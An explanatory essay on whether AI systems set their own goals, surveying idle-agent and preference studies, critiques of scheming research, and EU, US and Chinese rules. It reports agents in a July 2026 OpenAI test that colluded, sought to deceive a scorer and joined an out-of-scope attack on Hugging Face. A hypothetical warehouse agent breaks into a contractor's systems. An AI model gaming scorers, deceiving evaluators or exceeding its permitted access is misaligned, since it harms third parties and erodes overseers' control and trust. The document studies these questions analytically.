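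People seem to have goals of their own without having chosen their most basic ones. Nobody chooses to feel hunger or to care what their parents think, and adults revise some of their aims in light of their other aims. If a goal can't be one's own because it originated outside oneself, then people's goals aren't their own either, though Samuel thought it absurd to compare the human will to a machine's workings. A machine that revised its goals as people do, with no fixed objective above them, would come much closer to having a self-set final goal than Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which don't work this way.

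For now, people set the outermost objective, but the machine may not adopt it as a goal. In CoinRun, agents were rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the right. A proposer that is rewarded when a solver fails might learn to write puzzles that are merely confusing, and it might keep confusing people after its developers give it a different job.

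## Do present AI systems have goals of their own?

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that today's AI systems pursue their own goals, which differ from the goals of the people who build and use them. They argue that a system pursues a task as it understands it and develops subgoals along the way. They add that its ultimate objectives come from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls.

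Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems have subgoals. Because nobody fully controls training, it can also produce unintended goals, as it did in CoinRun, though this has to be demonstrated for each system. A system could have both kinds of goal without having adopted a final goal through its own deliberation. The obvious place to look for such a final goal is in an agent that has not been given a task.

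### Agents left alone

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A language model does nothing between prompts, so Szeider's program restarted the model each time it finished. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next. It could also save information to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who gave short answers and usually didn't start conversations. It couldn't run code or act on the outside world. Szeider gave each model three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in total.

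None of the agents acted aimlessly, and in seven runs the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, began with how ants find food. It noticed that computer scientists who base algorithms on ants could also mark bad routes, with what it called negative pheromones, and it designed an algorithm to do so. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs.

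In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it reread its notes about itself, concluded that it couldn't predict its behaviour in such detail, and made a vaguer prediction for the following cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did this every time, while GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects.

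Although nobody asked o3 for an algorithm about ants, the project can be read as a subgoal of the agents' instructions rather than a final goal that o3 set itself. Szeider's opening prompt told the agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but it also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. An agent that spends ten cycles exploring ants has done as it was told. The operator also influenced some of the runs. One Claude agent dropped a comparison between itself and a theorem in logic after the operator questioned it.

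Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect what the models learned in training. He suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have such a strong bias towards completing tasks that they make up a task when they don't have one. If so, the agents may have an unintended learned goal of producing something, whatever the subject. But a goal has to persist when circumstances change, and Szeider didn't test whether the agents' apparent goals did. For example, he could have deleted the o3 agent's notes on ants halfway through to see whether it returned to the subject or started on something else.

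The similarity between runs of the same model is also weaker evidence than it seems. Szeider used settings that make a model choose the likeliest next word almost every time, so one would expect repeated runs to resemble each other. (They don't always. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns.)

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended. The agents had few means of doing anything drastic, but they could easily have sent the operator a request. The agent on the ant project didn't ask for a computer to run the program on, though having one would have improved the project. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents will seek resources whenever resources would help. It comes from ten short cycles with models that companies have since replaced, so we can infer little from it about an agent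 that works for months.

### Putting preferences on a scale

Someone with nothing to do may still care how things turn out. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They listed 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They then asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick a particular letter regardless of the outcome it labels.

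To turn these choices into a scale, Mazeika and colleagues used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that a model gives each outcome a score, but that the score varies a little each time, following a bell curve. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher score on that occasion. The probability that it picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

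Here μ is an outcome's average score and σ is its spread, or standard deviation. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0 on average, each with a spread of 1. The average difference is 1 and the spread of the difference is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 1 by 1.41 gives 0.71, and about 76% of the bell curve lies below that point, so the model should choose A about 76% of the time. In practice, the researchers first observe how often the model chooses A, and a program then finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

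Some scores will always fit a single pair, so the method is informative only when the same scores must fit many pairs. Suppose a third outcome, C, scores −1 with the same spread. The model should then choose B over C 76% of the time and A over C about 92%. If it chose A over C only half the time, no set of scores of this kind would fit its choices well.

A model's preferences could also be circular. It might prefer the kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. If it decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers do. Mazeika and colleagues found that circles became rarer as models became larger and more capable, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. The scores also predicted other choices more accurately for larger models than for smaller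 ones.

The larger models treated gambles more consistently too, valuing each one at close to its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. *Institutional AI* describes a similar result from Seror, who gave moral dilemmas to about forty models. At least one model from each major developer chose as though it were following a fairly stable set of moral priorities.

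Another result bears on whether a machine would protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to evaluate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. For example, a model that would rather save a child than receive a kayak would come to prefer the kayak. Larger models tended to show a stronger dislike of futures that reversed their strongest preferences, as Bostrom and Omohundro would have expected. But disliking an imaginary change on a questionnaire is very different from resisting a real one, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show present models actively resisting.

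### What happens when "no preference" is an option

The best-known finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o seemed to value people's lives differently depending on where they lived. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this ratio from its choices between different numbers of people in different countries, and noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

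Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format of the question had created the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When the possible answers ranged from a strong preference for one country to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries, much as before. When they added "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer in 100% of the comparisons.

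This result counts against the idea that the model has a firm ranking of nationalities, but it is not decisive. A person who says they don't mind whether they have tea or coffee may still take tea four times out of five. Mazeika and colleagues also allowed for indifference by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" was counted as valuing the two equally. A tilt that remains after this is probably real in some sense, but it is hard to believe that a model that truly valued one life at ten others would say every time that it had no preference.

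Developers train models to say that all lives matter equally, but training also produced the answer that appears only under pressure. It is therefore unclear why that answer, rather than the neutral one, should be the model's real opinion. The model's actions would be better evidence. If it had to allocate ambulances between two countries, for example, one could see which answer its decisions resembled.

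Khan and colleagues tested something closer to a decision by having five models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They then changed details that should have made little difference. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking it to give reasons before its rating also significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions, though not the same three. In a separate survey, reversing the order of the answer options or changing the required answer format often shifted the model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

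By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues had found that the rankings given by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same when the questions were put in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. However, the models were ranking a far wider range of outcomes, including an asteroid strike and a gift of ten dollars. A model can rank those quite consistently and still lack a stable preference about the tone of a cover letter. Khan and colleagues say only that such preferences are not stable *in general*, and accept that they may be stable in particular cases.

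*Institutional AI* cites the work of Mazeika and colleagues as evidence that advanced models can have stable internal goals and values. "Values" is easier to defend than "goals", because a consistent ranking of outcomes gives a model a standard, but a goal also needs a mechanism for acting on that standard. A model that prefers lower poverty to a kayak doesn't act to reduce poverty after the questions end. The museum question comes closest to showing such a mechanism, but the models only had to name a painting, and even the largest often named one that wasn't at the top of their own ranking.

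If these preferences do guide what an agent does, they are most likely unintended learned goals. Nobody at OpenAI meant to teach GPT-4o an exchange rate between nationalities, and there is no sign that GPT-4o arrived at one by deliberating about what was worth caring about. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preference rankings of models from different companies became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect that the cause is overlap in the companies' training text.

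### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Some models have deceived or disobeyed the people in charge in tests where an assigned goal conflicted with other instructions or with those people's wishes. Testers usually supply the goal, so the tests mostly show subgoals that models adopt to reach it. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking.

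An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss because nobody staged it. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately began to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such agents under control.

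Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, rather than to get the answers, which they already had a way to produce. The agents believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way, and they were looking for a way around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, the check didn't exist.

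Understanding the scorer was clearly a subgoal, because it would help the agents get a passing score. It is less clear what kind of goal the passing score was.

A reader commenting on a post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the case, suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task. Talking to each other, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. On this view, everything they did was a subgoal of what OpenAI had asked for. One of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent, which supports this explanation.

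But passing the test was no longer the same as completing the task. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test contained flaws that nobody could exploit in the way it required. An agent that wanted to do what OpenAI had asked could have tried for a while and then reported that the task couldn't be done. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway. They resemble the warehouse agent that held down the reading on its electricity meter after the reading had stopped affecting the bill. If they looked for a way to pass because training had rewarded them for passing, then they had learned a goal that nobody intended, which was to get a passing score.

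The agents can't have completely misunderstood what people wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in regardless. Thorstad took some comfort from GPT-4o knowing better than to give everyone tumours, but in July 2026 this kind of understanding did not stop agents from acting against what people wanted. At least one agent, however, refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

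Some agents also took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would not normally do this. Part of the explanation is that some of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by the way they had seen the answer. They could pass only if the group found a method that worked for everyone, so they had little to lose by helping. The investigators also describe agents acting for the good of the group, and one can't rule out that some had come to care about the group's success more than their own. If so, the group's success had changed from a subgoal into a more lasting goal, as collecting keys did for the agents that ignored the chests.

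Many of the agents also got their immediate aims from one another. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent rather than to a person. Arbel and colleagues point out that a goal need not belong to one model or one running copy of it, since a group of agents may share a goal or work at cross purposes. But the coordinating agent was also trying to get a passing score, so the aims it passed on still came from the test.

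All of this depends partly on what the agents wrote while working. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also omit what determined its behaviour. But the agents' actions fit the stated motive well. They spent days on ways to deceive the scorer, which would make little sense if they had talked about scores but wanted something else.

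The investigators report no sign that any agent considered whether passing tests was worth doing and decided that it was. So the case is poor evidence that AI systems set their own final goals, whichever of the other explanations is right. Choosing between those explanations would require knowing more about how OpenAI trained the models. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such cases to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

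### Washoe, Nim and the orange

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers and journalists were thrilled, and by 1978 many experts thought that apes were about to master human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same from a chimpanzee named Nim, but when he later reviewed video recordings of his project, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sentence had 16 signs and began "give orange me give eat orange me eat orange".

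*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, which the field calls scheming. It argues that this research leans on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes models in language that assumes they have beliefs and desires. The researchers think the risk is serious enough to need better evidence, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

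Their example of a misleading anecdote is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire someone online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and did the browsing for the model. The full exchange isn't public, so nobody outside the project can check how much the model was encouraged to lie.

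They also describe a simple control. When a model receives two conflicting instructions and wavers between doing its task and letting someone shut it down, the result sounds like the beginning of a rebellion. The experimenters could create the same conflict by telling the model to recommend one pudding and then informing it that another is better. If it wavered just as much, that would show how models respond to contradictory instructions, rather than a hidden preference for one pudding.

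The same approach would help with Szeider's idle agents. Replacing the word "exploration" in the prompt with "rest" or "trade" would show whether o3 still produced an algorithm. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they added a neutral answer to a question that had lacked one.

Summerfield and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that a language model may have no character of its own to which a goal could belong. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which doesn't lead audiences to conclude that he is violent in real life. In a side experiment that illustrates the point, Szeider asked the models to rate their own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 when it continued from its own earlier runs, but an average of 9.3 when it continued runs that Claude Sonnet 4 had begun and inherited Claude's notes and musings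 as its own.

If a few pages of text can change how a model describes itself that much, its statements about its goals don't deserve much trust. But its conduct can still do harm. An actor who robs a real bank while in character has still robbed it, and Hugging Face had to deal with a real attack. A role can also come with a goal that lasts as long as the role does, even if the same model lacks that goal in another conversation.

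Arbel and colleagues give another reason not to wait until someone settles what models really believe or desire. Their legal proposals depend on a system changing its behaviour when a penalty would get in the way of its goal, not on whether it is conscious or has other morally important mental features. This answers the complaint about mental language fairly well, since one can check how a system responds to penalties without deciding what it feels. The complaint about anecdotes and missing controls still stands, because one would have to identify the goal correctly to know which penalties would work.

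The Hugging Face incident happened a year after Summerfield and colleagues published their criticism, and it meets some of their demands. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents, and the investigators counted how many took part. But the investigators freely described the agents' motives in human terms, and an incident has no control group.

The comparison with apes weakens claims about goals less than it weakens claims about language. Terrace's explanation of Nim's signing was that Nim had learned to keep making signs until someone gave him what he wanted. If so, Nim wasn't using grammar, but he still wanted something, such as an orange. Summerfield and colleagues themselves liken this to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to get its reward without doing what the reward was for. A similarly unexciting explanation of the July agents is that they kept trying things that might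 produce a passing score. On this explanation, they needn't have been plotting against anyone, but they were still after something.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, as when an agent with a programming problem decides to download software that will help. The disagreement is over whether the evidence shows anything more.

An experiment could help to settle whether AI agents have a learned goal of getting a passing score. Researchers could give impossible tasks to three groups of agents in a secure simulation. They would tell the first group that a program would score its work. They would tell the second that nobody would score it and that the developers only wanted to know whether the flaw could be exploited. They would tell the third that a well-supported report that the task was impossible would earn full marks. Agents that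 wanted to help the developers should readily submit honest reports in the second and third groups. Agents with a learned goal of passing should also do so in the third group, where an honest report earns full marks, but in the second they might still look for a scorer.

The result would be hard to interpret if the agents didn't believe what they were told. In July they spent days trying to get round a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. An agent might search for a hidden scorer simply because it had learned to expect one. The researchers would therefore have to give the agents good reason to believe them, perhaps through many unscored tasks, and then see whether they stopped searching.

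## What do existing rules say about machine goals?

The main laws on advanced AI impose duties based on how capable a system is or what damage it does. Most of these duties are to assess risks and report them to the authorities. The laws mention goals mainly as something developers should watch for. They don't regulate goals directly, as a law would if it banned the sale of any system that tries to keep itself running.

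### Objectives in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions goals in its first definition. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) explain that developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a reward that the system should maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that people may be able to deduce from the system's behaviour. They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings.

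This fits the CoinRun agents well. Their explicit objective was the coin, and anyone who watched them run past it could deduce an implicit one, reaching the right-hand end of the level. *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. For example, the warehouse agent's intended purpose was to cut the energy bill, but its objective was a low meter reading.

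European lawmakers therefore recognised that a machine may aim at something other than what people want from it, but this part of the Act imposes no duties when the two differ. The definition only determines which systems the Act covers, and it includes systems with strange implicit objectives in the same way as those with harmless ones. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

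The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rely on a system's intended purpose instead. Providers must assess the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse. Faroldi, who studies the law and ethics of AI, argued in 2021 that the Act as first proposed could not deal with artificial general intelligence, because its provisions depended on a system having an intended purpose. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which partly meets his objection.

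The AI Act's high-risk rules contain something close to a requirement of corrigibility. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can halt them with a stop button or something similar. The button is of little use if the machine can persuade the overseer not to press it, but the Act also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a provider who knew its machine could do this couldn't rely on the button alone. Companies don't have to comply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

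### Loss of control in the European code

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The strictest rules therefore depend on a model's capability, roughly measured by computing power, whether or not it has goals. A small model with an alarming goal would normally fall outside them.

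*Recital 110*, also in the European Commission's edition, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. The more detailed *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

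The word "or" makes this a broad definition. People have lost control in this sense if they can still switch a model off but can't reliably get it to do as they say. The code covers only systemic risks, which have to be large and able to spread widely, so a chatbot wouldn't qualify just because it sometimes ignores an instruction.

The code also names goals outright. It lists tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk, among them misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI systems, "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to goal modification. Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that machines would protect their goals has become an item on a compliance checklist. Elsewhere the code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company's computers.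 (The weights are the numbers that training has set and that determine how a model behaves.)

These rules don't forbid a company to release a model that pursues goals or resists changes to them. The company has to work out how people might lose control of the model, test it, estimate the risk, and decide whether that risk is acceptable by criteria the company has written and justified itself. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Independent evaluators should normally test the model too, and under the code at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

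These tests are supposed to show how the model would behave outside the test. That standard is hard to meet for unintended goals. For example, watching the CoinRun agents on their training levels for 20 days would not have revealed the wrong goal. The code tells companies to guard against models that deceive their testers, but a model with the wrong goal can pass the tests without deceiving anyone.

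Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a company to correct problems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases and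 is building its own secure test environments.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the safety requests covered outside evaluations, security and the monitoring of models after release. A separate set of requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies.

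Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question bears most directly on goals, because the investigators of the July attack had to work out the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders. Its supporters, who include Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Their complaint seems fair, because a company's report that it found no sign of power-seeking could read much the same whether the company had searched thoroughly or barely at all.

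### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law's approach structured transparency, in which companies publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and the state gathers evidence for later regulation. The largest developers must also send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

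The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Another clause covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Theft normally requires an intention to deprive the owner of something, and the act leaves open whether anyone applying the clause must decide what the model was trying to do or should consider only what it did.

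Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, these incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The only incident on the enacted law's list that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

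A developer doesn't have to report such deception if it happened in a test designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, since researchers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour without having to report each instance, but it could be awkward to apply. OpenAI's test of July 2026, for example, wasn't designed to find out whether the agents would deceive the scorer.

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. The legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), attribute catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and mention loss of control as an example. The legislature presumably regarded it as a malfunction, as Samuel would have, since losing control of a machine isn't a malicious use. But the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal without any malfunction, and a model could escape its developer's control because of such a goal.

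Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what loss of control concretely means. To help them, its researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control. A scale of this kind would be useful because the term now covers both an agent that ignores a manager for an afternoon and a system that nobody can ever switch off.

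New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording came closer than California's SB 53 to describing a machine with its own goals, although it would also have covered a subgoal that the user hadn't thought of. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, but New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

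### China's framework and the White House accord

Chinese officials have described the danger more boldly than American or European lawmakers. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. A second edition, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance for developers and users and sets no penalties of its own.

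On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what they called super intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord. As press reports describe them, these promises concern how the companies are run, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant without assessing its models' goals.

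### How companies write goals down

Under the European code, companies should tell the AI Office which principles they intend a model to follow and how it is meant to rank them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on this subject and use them in training. The two companies disagree about whether a model should have values of its own.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. Since a revision in September 2025, it has allowed a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the Spec itself. The model must not adopt any other goal as an end in itself, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power. Subgoals are allowed within limits. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which sets out which subgoals the model may pursue and what side effects are acceptable. If the warehouse manager and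 his agent had agreed on such a scope, it would have settled whether the agent could ask for the heating schedule.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic hopes Claude will hold its values as its own and not merely obey them, because it doubts that a model that cared only about obedience would behave well if it ever stopped obeying. For now, though, Claude is supposed to put what Anthropic calls broad safety above its other values. It may argue with a decision or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to prevent people with the proper authority from correcting it or shutting it down.

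This priority is meant to hold even when Claude is confident that the people are mistaken, because Anthropic thinks imperfect training could give a model bad values that it doesn't recognise as bad. The priority is hard to reconcile with the kind of machine Totschnig describes, which acts on its own judgment of what is worthwhile. Anthropic acknowledges the tension and presents the arrangement as suited to a period when people can't yet verify a model's values.

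In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine correction, and Claude can comply by leaving the off switch alone. Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to bring about as many corrections as possible, so the constitution gives Claude no reason to provoke them, whereas the paperclip machine that valued being corrected did have a reason.

The two approaches often lead to the same conduct. Suppose a manager tells an agent to turn off the heating on a freezing night, though he knows a guard is asleep in the building. Claude should refuse because it cares about the guard, and a model that follows the Model Spec should refuse because OpenAI's rules against causing serious harm outrank the manager's instructions. If the manager then switched the agent off, neither model should resist. The difference would matter more when the written rules don't cover a situation, since Claude would have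 to rely on its values and OpenAI's model on its best interpretation of the purpose of its instructions.

Even if Claude adopts Anthropic's values as its own, it would not have set its own final goals in the strongest sense, because Anthropic wrote those values. Neither company's document can show what a model has learned. About ten months after OpenAI introduced its rule against additional goals, its agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored.

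No law requires the companies to keep these documents unchanged. But once a company has told a regulator how it intends a model to behave, the regulator has something to compare the model's behaviour with.

### Burst pipes

Suppose the warehouse agent runs on a leading company's newest model, which is sold in Europe. The manager asks the agent to cut the energy bill and goes on holiday. The agent decides it needs to control the heating, finds a flaw in the heating contractor's computers, breaks in and turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, flooding the warehouse and the flat next door. The developer had not foreseen that the model would break into anything to save energy.

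Under the European code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to property. The first report has to cover the damage, the chain of events and the developer's response. The root cause analysis is not due until the final report, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The subgoal would appear in that analysis as part of the explanation. The code calls for the model's inputs and outputs and the safeguards that failed, but not for a finding about the model's goals.

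In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the flood had injured the neighbour, the developer would have to decide whether this was a loss of control. The manager could have switched the agent off at any time if he had been watching. He had also never told it not to break in, so it's unclear whether he had lost the ability to direct it or just hadn't used that ability.

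Suppose the agent breaks in but the contractor notices before anything freezes, and the breach is too minor to count as serious. The agent has the same subgoal and is just as willing to pursue it, but the developer may have no deadline for reporting the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this gap in a real case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki without doing any measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The code can still require a company to review its safety framework after a near miss, but that review doesn't alert anyone outside the company.

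The Next Web points to a second gap. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk begin when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. Signatories of the code accept that they should also manage risks during development. But a developer's strangest models are often unreleased, and California's requirement to assess internal use addresses them more directly.

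The neighbour could sue the company that made the agent, and perhaps the developer of the model inside it. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software, including AI. The neighbour would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. These rules don't cover property used only for business, so the warehouse company would have to seek compensation for its flooded stock under its contract or ordinary negligence law.

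Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm by itself. They can still argue that they took proper care or that the harm was unforeseeable. The second argument would be weak here, because courts in common-law countries usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and researchers have warned since at least 2008 that capable agents will seek resources and access that help with their tasks.

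The goal therefore matters in these lawsuits mainly as evidence. If the manager told the agent to cut the bill by any means necessary, his instruction helps explain the break-in, and his employer may owe the contractor money. If training taught the model to treat a locked system as just another obstacle, that suggests the model is defective. The cost of replacing the neighbour's carpet is the same in either case, and a person or a company pays it, because the model owns nothing and no court would recognise it as a defendant.

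In early December 2026 the texts stood as follows.

| Text | What it contains on goals | What it mainly regulates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Explicit or implicit objectives", which may differ from the intended purpose | Developers' handling of risk, with the strictest rules for the most capable models | Commission enforcement for general-purpose models since August 2026; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
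| EU code of practice | Goal-pursuing, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification as sources of risk | Developers' testing, safeguards and reports | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Models that evade control or deceive their developer | Developers' disclosures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Originally, autonomous behaviour that no user requested; later amended towards SB 53 | Developers' disclosures and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
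| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI that seeks resources and control | Nothing directly; it is guidance | Not binding |
| White House accord | Nothing in the reported terms | Companies' internal controls and audits | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's constitution | Values that Claude should hold as its own, without resisting correction | The model's values and conduct | Company policy |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No final goals beyond those that follow from instructions and the Spec | The model's goals and conduct | Company policy |

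## Should such machines be governed as products, legal actors or persons?

Legally, the agent that burst the pipes was software that one company made and another used. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed giving such machines duties of their own, property rights or even moral equality with people. Most argue that this would make the machines easier to govern, though some argue that certain machines would deserve it.

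### The maker pays

There is a good case for treating such machines only as products. Nobody has to decide what the machine wants, and anyone it harms can sue a company, which has money and can change how the machine behaves.

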